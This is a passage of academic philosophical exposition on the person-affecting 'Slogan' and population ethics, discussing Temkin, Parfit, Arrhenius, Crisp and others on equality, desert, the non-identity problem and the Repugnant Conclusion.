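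Temkin also argues that even if some desire theory did support the Slogan, it wouldn't support the arguments that rely on it. Any plausible version will count the desires bound up with a person's deepest projects, and for some people those include equality. So when Wilt Chamberlain gets rich in Nozick's example, this is worse for anyone whose life's work is the pursuit of equality. A critic of equality can avoid this objection by choosing a case without such people. If nobody in Chamberlain's world cares about inequality, then on the desire theory it is bad for nobody, and the Slogan implies that it isn't bad in itself. Telic egalitarians, who think inequality can be bad whether or not anybody minds, still have to reject this argument.

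Objective-list theories hold that some things, typically including knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Temkin thinks that once we accept a similar list of what makes outcomes good, we have little reason to assume that everything on it must benefit someone. We could instead put moral ideals on the list of things that are good for people. That might make the Slogan true, but it would be "robbing it of its teeth", because justice and equality could then be good for people too.

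Nils Holtug replied in "Good for Whom?" (2003) that Temkin's case for thinking that no theory of well-being can support the Slogan is hardly conclusive. Temkin shows that we can combine each theory of well-being with a different theory of outcomes, and that the combination often looks attractive. This leaves a gap, because a defender of the Slogan doesn't need to derive it from a theory of well-being. The Slogan only has to be consistent with that theory and plausible on other grounds. Temkin's argument therefore depends mostly on the cases about desert and the graves, which are his reasons for thinking that the theory of outcomes should differ from the theory of well-being.

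### Which ideals are good for people?

The three theories leave defenders of the Slogan with a dilemma. If they take a narrow view of what is good for people, the Slogan excludes many ideals besides equality, including some they probably accept. If they take a view broad enough to accommodate those ideals, egalitarians can claim that equality is also good for people, and the Slogan no longer counts against equality.

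Ramsay thinks we can avoid this by taking a view that is broad about some values but not others. He argues that we can understand the value of rights, virtue, freedom and autonomy in terms of how they affect people for better or worse, but not the value of equality of outcome. Temkin himself allows that freedom might be valuable only because it is good for people. The Slogan also doesn't require a free or virtuous person to be better off overall. If keeping a promise makes someone's life worse on the whole, her virtue can still be good for her in one respect.

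Equality does seem different from freedom and virtue. We can usually say whether a woman is free or virtuous without knowing how well off people are on the other side of the world. But suppose those people's level of well-being falls from 200 to 100, which is also her level. She is now equal to them, but nothing else about her life has changed, so it is strange to think that this is good for her. An egalitarian who agrees with Broome might answer that unfairness can be bad for people who don't know about it, just as betrayal can. The comparison is imperfect, because friends who betray her do something to her, whereas distant people can be better off than her through luck, without doing anything to her.

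Dennis McKerlie, whose view Shaver discusses, suggests a different way to separate equality from the other ideals. Under his revised Slogan, we can make an outcome better only by making at least one person's life better. This can include adding something objectively valuable to the life, even if it isn't in the person's interest. Virtue and knowledge would pass this test, but equality wouldn't, because it is not a feature of any one life. Shaver objects that if relations between people can also be objectively valuable, it is unclear why only the features of individual lives should count.

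So there may be a principled view of well-being that includes freedom and excludes equality. Temkin would say that critics of equality can't assume such a view while philosophers still disagree about what belongs on the list. That is fair, but it doesn't help him defend his own position. In *Egalitarianism Defended* he says he doesn't find Broome's broad view of well-being plausible, and he treats equality as an impersonal ideal. He therefore has to show that the Slogan is false, while an egalitarian like Broome can accept it and say that inequality is bad for the worse off.

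Desert is harder for Ramsay than freedom or virtue. He says the Slogan can accommodate desert as well as priority because it leaves open how to weight people's gains and losses. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius describes similar "meritarian" theories, in which the value of an outcome depends on how much well-being people deserve as well as how much they have. This weighting works well when a saint and a sinner compete for the same benefit. If the saint's gains count for more, it is better to give ten units to the saint than to the sinner, and the Slogan permits this because the saint is better off.

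Weighting doesn't work for the two afterlives, where the only change is that each sinner gains 70. Each gain adds 70 to the value of the outcome if we give it full weight, and nothing if we give it no weight. To make the second afterlife worse, we have to give the gains a negative weight. With a weight of minus one half, for example, each gain lowers the value by 35. But then the outcome is worse although it is worse for no one, which the Slogan rules out. So if we keep the Slogan, weighting can explain why we shouldn't be pleased when sinners prosper, but not why we should think it bad. Ramsay would have to say that desert supports only the first of these judgments, or agree with Broome that the saints are worse off.

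### Crisp's exception for desert

Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and compassion*, asks why the impersonal content of an ideal should matter to us if it "makes no difference to anyone's life". Yet he also finds proportional justice appealing, and his "welfarist restriction" makes room for it. The restriction applies only to choices that don't affect how many people exist or who they are. In those choices, a feature that leaves someone undeservedly worse off than in an alternative can count in an outcome's favor only to the extent that someone else is better off, and not undeservedly so.

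Blinding the sighted leaves them undeservedly worse off and benefits nobody, so the resulting equality doesn't count in its favor. The sinners are worse off in the first afterlife than in the second, but they deserve to be, so justice can count in favor of the first. Crisp therefore reaches the verdict most people want in both cases.

Temkin finds the exception ad hoc. He can see why someone might think there are no impersonal ideals, or that there are many, but not why there should be exactly one. If Crisp can qualify the restriction to allow for desert, Temkin thinks we have as much reason to qualify it again for comparative fairness, which would also allow for equality. He imagines that a few people happen to find some rare berries that make them immortal. A child who is going to die complains that it isn't fair that her friend Katie doesn't have to. Temkin thinks the child is right, even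 though the berries haven't shortened her own life, and that it would be unfair even if she had never heard of them.

Crisp describes his restriction as equivalent to the Slogan apart from its exceptions, but it is weaker than that because it limits only features that leave someone worse off. The beauty of a planet that nobody will ever see leaves no one worse off, so it can count in an outcome's favor under Crisp's restriction but not under the Slogan. The exception also doesn't admit everything that proportional justice supports. Suppose two people both deserve 80, and bad luck has left one of them at 20. Lowering the other to 20 would make them equal again, which is an improvement according to proportional justice if they have acted equally well. But on the natural reading of Crisp's restriction, the change can't count as an improvement, because the person who falls doesn't deserve to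 be at 20. Crisp can therefore reject leveling down even among adults who have acted equally well, which he could not do on the basis of proportional justice alone.

That makes the restriction more attractive, though it still needs a reason for treating desert differently. One possible reason is Doran's idea that impersonal value has to come from what people willfully do, which would include desert but not luck. But anyone who treats desert differently in this way has to abandon the thought behind Crisp's question, that an ideal can't matter when it does nobody any good. If that were true, it couldn't matter that sinners get what they deserve in a world where this helps no one.

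Temkin grants, at least for the sake of argument, that only sentient individuals are proper objects of moral concern. It doesn't follow that their well-being is all that matters about them. People can also act freely, love one another, seek the truth and come to deserve things. Temkin thinks these capacities give rise to values that wouldn't exist without sentient beings but don't consist only in making someone better off.

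## Choices that decide who will exist

The same saints and sinners exist in both of Temkin's afterlives. The Slogan faces a different difficulty when a choice affects who exists. Parfit imagines that Clare can conceive a child now or wait two months. A child conceived now would have a disease that has no early effects but kills at 40. If Clare waits, she will conceive a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think that she ought to wait and that it would be worse if she didn't.

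It is hard to say for whom it would be worse if Clare didn't wait. The first child's life would probably be well worth living, and if Clare had waited, that child would never have existed. This is the non-identity problem. Parfit thinks people miss it because they can truly say that waiting would be better for "her child", which is true only if the phrase means whichever child Clare turns out to have. In a contrasting case, Ruth is already pregnant and can take a painless treatment that would let her child live to 80 instead of 40. Refusing the treatment would be worse for that child, so we can call the refusal worse without violating the Slogan.

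Temkin has a version about a whole generation. On the "live for today" policy, people have children immediately and use up natural resources. On the "take care of tomorrow" policy, they conserve resources and have children a few years later. Suppose that the parents are now at 100:

| Policy | Parents | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Live for today | 110 | 60 |
| Take care of tomorrow | 95 | 95 |

Temkin takes from Parfit the premises that the two policies would produce different children, because later conceptions involve different sperm and eggs, and that we cannot harm people who will never exist, even by failing to conceive them. Given these premises, "Live for today" is worse for nobody, because the parents do better, the children it produces would not otherwise have existed, and the children the other policy would have produced never exist. So the Slogan implies that "Live for today" is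 not worse in any respect. Temkin thinks it is worse overall, but to refute the Slogan he needs only to show that it is worse in one respect.

Temkin stipulates that the parents lose in no respect. If they would be ashamed of what they had done, for example, we could call the policy worse without giving up the Slogan. But that would be an odd defense of the Slogan. The policy seems bad because the children are at 60 when there could have been children at 95.

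### Extra lives, extinction and hell

Suppose that existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. The Slogan then implies that adding people with happy lives makes the outcome neither better nor worse, if nobody else is affected in any respect.

Parfit asked about such a case in the Princeton seminar. Some of the students had said that adding the extra people would make things worse because it would create inequality. The Slogan supports Parfit's side, but it also implies that the extra lives are no improvement. In a published version that Temkin quotes, Parfit asks why it is bad "that these people are alive" if their lives are worth living and they affect no one else. A reader who doesn't accept the Slogan could still find this hard to answer, because there seems to be nothing bad about good lives.

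Extinction is a harder case. Parfit imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves them unable to have children, so human history ends when they die. If nobody alive loses in any respect, the Slogan implies that this outcome is in no way worse than the survival of humanity. Parfit thinks this implication is deeply mistaken, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years. People who are neutral about making happy people may accept it.

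The next case is more difficult for defenders of the Slogan. Arrhenius calls it Bliss or Hell in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?* (2009). People alive now will fare equally well whatever they do, but they can determine whether everyone in the future has a hellish life or an excellent one. The two possible future populations are the same size and have no members in common. If existing is neither better nor worse for anyone than never existing, the hellish future is worse for nobody, so the Slogan implies that it is no worse than the excellent one.

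Defenders of the Slogan can say that the hellish future is worse if a life of suffering is worse for a person than never existing, even though a good life is not better. But this asymmetry does not help in Arrhenius's version of the case, where the choice is between lives barely worth living and excellent lives. The Slogan again implies that neither future is worse. It is also unclear what could justify the asymmetry. Parfit argues that if causing someone to exist can be bad for that person, even though not existing would not have been better for him, then causing someone to exist can be good for that person in the same way.

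### Three outcomes in a circle

Critics often say that person-affecting principles rank outcomes in a circle. Arrhenius's example involves three equally large groups of people. The numbers are illustrative, and a dash means that a group never exists.

| Outcome | x-people | y-people | z-people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | – |
| B | – | 20 | 10 |
| C | 10 | – | 20 |

The y-people are better off in B than in A, and the others exist in only one of the two outcomes, so B is better for some and worse for no one. Likewise, C is better than B for the z-people, A is better than C for the x-people, and neither change is worse for anyone. If all these changes are improvements, then B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. But "better than" seems to be transitive, so if C is better than B and B is better than A, C must be better than A.

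The Slogan alone doesn't produce this circle. It implies only that A is not better than B, B is not better than C, and C is not better than A, which is consistent with all three being equally good. To get the circle, Arrhenius adds a dominance clause, under which an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. But this clause follows from the Slogan and the same further premise that yields the strong Pareto principle, so defenders of the Slogan can't just dismiss the circle as a problem for other views.

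They could weaken the clause so that two outcomes are incomparable whenever they are incomparable for somebody. Arrhenius replies by comparing a world where a vast number of people suffer horribly with one where all of them have excellent lives, and so does one extra person. The weaker clause makes these outcomes incomparable because of the extra person, which is hard to believe.

One of Parfit's cases is a more serious problem for the Slogan because it does not depend on a dominance clause. The numbers are lengths of life in years, and each year is an equal benefit.

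| Outcome | Mary | Kate | Ruth | Jill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 50 | – | – |
| E | – | 60 | 25 | – |
| F | – | – | 30 | 10 |

D contains 120 years of life, E contains 85 and F only 40. Parfit thinks it is clear that D is better than E and E better than F. But Kate is the only person who exists in both D and E, and she lives longer in E. D is therefore better than E for nobody, so the Slogan implies that D is not better. By the same argument, with Ruth in place of Kate, the Slogan implies that E is not better than F. Parfit uses the case against a different narrow principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it is worse for people. He says that such a principle is mistaken because it leaves out everyone who exists in only one of the outcomes.

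### Restricting the Slogan to the same people

The simplest repair is to apply the Slogan only when the same people exist in both outcomes, as Crisp does with his welfarist restriction. This weakens the case against equality very little, because the same people exist before and after the better off fall from 200 to 100. But the restriction does not answer Temkin's case about the saints and sinners.

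Choices about who will exist are common, though Temkin notes that some people regard them as a narrow and peculiar exception. Parfit points out that most of our choices between policies change the details of people's lives, and therefore which children they have, and that these effects spread over time. If we choose a cheap energy policy that warms the planet, most of the people killed by floods and droughts centuries later would never have existed under the alternative policy. The restricted Slogan has no implications for such long-term choices.

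Restricting the Slogan to choices that don't affect who will exist also needs a reason. The Slogan seems obvious when we ask, rhetorically, how an outcome could be worse if it is worse for no one. Anyone who grants that Clare's choice can make things worse without being worse for anyone has an answer to that question, and it is fair to ask why that answer is never available when the population is fixed. One possible reason is that the Slogan only approximates a broader principle about what is good for people, and the two coincide when the same people exist.

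### Can existing be better for someone?

Another way to repair the Slogan is to claim that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. If a hellish life is worse for someone than never existing, then the hellish future in Bliss or Hell is worse for the people in it, and the Slogan no longer prevents us from judging that future worse.

Arrhenius quotes a well-known argument by Broome that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing. If it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then it would have been worse for her if she had never lived. But in that case she would not have existed, so it could not have been worse for her. Arrhenius points out that the argument works equally well against the claim that existing can be worse for someone, so it doesn't support treating good and bad lives differently.

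Holtug rejects the inference in the second step. In his view, "better for" and "worse for" apply only where the person exists. Living can therefore be better for a woman who does live, although nothing would have been worse for her if she hadn't. Arrhenius finds this unacceptable, because it seems a conceptual truth that if one state is better for someone than another, the second is worse for her than the first. He suggests instead that "one state is better for her than another" means that a guardian angel who cared only about her well-being would choose the first state for her. The angel would choose a good life for her over no life, and no life over a wretched one. Arrhenius concedes that this may not capture everything we ordinarily mean by "better for".

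Even if one of these accounts succeeds, the Slogan still needs rewording, as Arrhenius (2015) explains in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*. A world where everyone has an excellent life is clearly better than one that also contains many extra people in hell. But if the first world is the actual one, the people in hell don't exist, so it is better for nobody. Following Holtug, Arrhenius therefore considers a weaker version, on which A is better than B only if A would be better than B for someone who would exist if either A or B came about.

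This weaker version of the Slogan lets us say that Clare should wait, because waiting would be better for the child who would live to 80 and would otherwise never exist. But having a child now would also be better for the child who would live to 40, so the weaker version permits the opposite ranking too. It excludes no ranking when each outcome contains someone with a good life who is missing from the other. It does exclude some rankings in other cases. If we add a hundred people at well-being level 20 to a hundred at level 80, the average falls from 80 to 50, so a theory that ranks outcomes by average well-being implies that the addition makes the outcome worse. The weaker version rules that out, because the addition is worse for no one.

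Many people are drawn to person-affecting views by the hope of avoiding what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population whose members all have very good lives, there is a better one, much larger, whose members' lives are all barely worth living. Arrhenius argues that the repair makes this conclusion harder to avoid. Consider these outcomes:

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| First | 1 million at 90 |
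| Second | the same million at 91, and 100 million others at 1 |
| Third | the same 101 million, all at 2 |

If a life at 1 is better for a person than no life, the second outcome is better than the first for everyone who exists in either, so it seems it must be better. The third outcome is perfectly equal and has a higher total than the second, 202 million against 191 million. If the third is at least as good as the second, it is better than the first. Arrhenius's general version needs to assume only that, with enough people at the bottom, moving from the second kind of outcome to the third does not make things worse.

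One might blame the claim that existing can be better for someone, but Arrhenius has another argument that doesn't use it. Suppose we resist the Repugnant Conclusion by insisting that the first outcome is at least as good as one with 101 million people at 3. That larger population at 3 is better than the same people at 2, which we have supposed to be at least as good as the second outcome. So the first outcome must be better than the second. But it is better for nobody, since the original million are at 90 instead of 91, so the Slogan implies that it can't be better. Anyone who hoped to use the Slogan to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion therefore has to give up either the Slogan or one of the other assumptions, all of which look modest.

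### Parfit's wide principle

Parfit accepts that Clare's first child would not have been worse off if it had never existed. Following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, he says that being caused to exist can still be good for someone, which he calls an existential benefit. He avoids Broome's argument because he claims only that existing can be good for a person, not that it is better for her than never existing. Similarly, he says, being killed can harm us even though the dead are not badly off, because the rest of our lives would have been good.

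His wide principle is that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another would have, whether or not they are the same people. A life of 40 years benefits Clare's first child less than a life of 80 years would benefit the second, so conceiving now is in one way worse. The same reasoning applies to the energy policy and to extinction. Under this principle, the three outcomes in the circle are equally good, since each provides the same benefits.

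But if benefiting people more means giving them a larger total, the principle leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and Parfit rejected it for that reason in 1984. In 2017 he revived it in a dual form, on which an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. A hundred billion people who each get a benefit of 1 have a hundred times the total of a million people who each get 1,000, but each of the million gets a thousand times as much. Parfit thinks the difference per person matters more, so on his view the outcome with a million people is better.

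In *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, Masny (2019) replies that we only need to add more people. With ten trillion people at 1, the total is ten thousand times that of the first population, while the benefit to each is still only a thousand times smaller. If a tenfold advantage lets benefits to each prevail in Parfit's case, it seems that the same advantage should let total benefits prevail here. Parfit never states this mirror-image rule, but he says that much greater benefits to all can outweigh slightly greater benefits to each.

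Parfit suggests at the end of the paper that perhaps greater numbers can never compensate for a very large loss in the quality of lives. Masny tests this by supposing that numbers can't compensate for a fall in quality by more than a factor of ten. Take a thousand people at 100, a million at 10 and a billion at 1. At each step, quality falls by only a factor of ten and the total grows a hundredfold, so each step is an improvement. By transitivity, which Parfit accepts, the billion people at 1 are the best outcome. But quality falls by a factor of a hundred from the first outcome to the last, so the limit implies that the first is better. Masny concludes that the dual principle can't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, though it may make the conclusion easier to accept. If we merely add up well-being, little more than a billion people at 1 would outweigh a million at 1,000, whereas the tenfold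 rule requires ten trillion.

Temkin grants that a wide principle can handle the non-identity problem, but objects that it leaves no more room for impersonal ideals than the Slogan does. Suppose that three people would all be at welfare level 50 in one outcome, and three different people would be at 40, 50 and 60 in another. The total benefit is 150 either way. Telic egalitarians think the second outcome is worse in one way because it is unequal. If outcomes can differ in value only by benefiting people more or less, the egalitarians are mistaken, just as they are if the Slogan is true.

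This is an objection to treating the wide principle as a complete account of what makes one outcome worse than another. Parfit's wording gives one way an outcome can be worse and leaves open whether there are others, so an egalitarian could accept it and add that inequality is also bad. Critics of equality who want to replace the Slogan with a wide principle need a version that rules out any other way. The non-identity problem gives them no reason to accept that version, because Clare's case shows only that benefits to different possible people matter.

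### Temkin's later narrow view

Temkin rejects the Slogan but sees some value in narrow person-affecting considerations. He makes some use of them in a 2012 book, which he summarizes in *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin 2014). On his Narrow Person-Affecting View, we should want the people who will exist regardless of our choice to be as well off as possible. We should ignore how people fare if their existence depends on our choice, except that we should avoid harming them. On this view, someone is harmed only if she would have been better off in another available outcome.

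For example, ten billion people at 1,000 are considering settling another planet.

| Option | Original people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,100 | ten billion at 800 |
| Second | 800 | the same new people at 1,100 |
| Third | 800 | ten billion different new people at 1,100 |

The three options have the same total and average well-being, and a wide principle ranks them equally. Temkin's narrow view also ranks the first two equally when they are the only alternatives to staying put, because once we are going to create particular people, their interests count as much as anyone's. But in a choice between the first and third options, the narrow view favors the first. It benefits the original people, and the new people have good lives and could not have been better off. Temkin expects many readers to agree, partly for these reasons. He admits that the view is implausible in non-identity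 cases and many others, so he is not reviving the Slogan as a test that every value must pass.

On this view, an outcome's goodness depends partly on what else could have happened, and Temkin thinks this threatens the transitivity of "better than". Parfit objects that saving ten lives is better than saving five whether or not anybody could save them, so an outcome's goodness can't depend on which other outcomes we could bring about. He allows that the available alternatives may affect what we ought to do. A person might be right to give a dying man one more year instead of ensuring that a longer-lived person exists later, even if the outcome is worse.

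In *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, Ross (2015) argues that all of Temkin's formulations of the narrow view face serious problems, and proposes an alternative meant to keep their spirit. Ross also argues that we can accept a person-affecting view of this kind without giving up transitivity.
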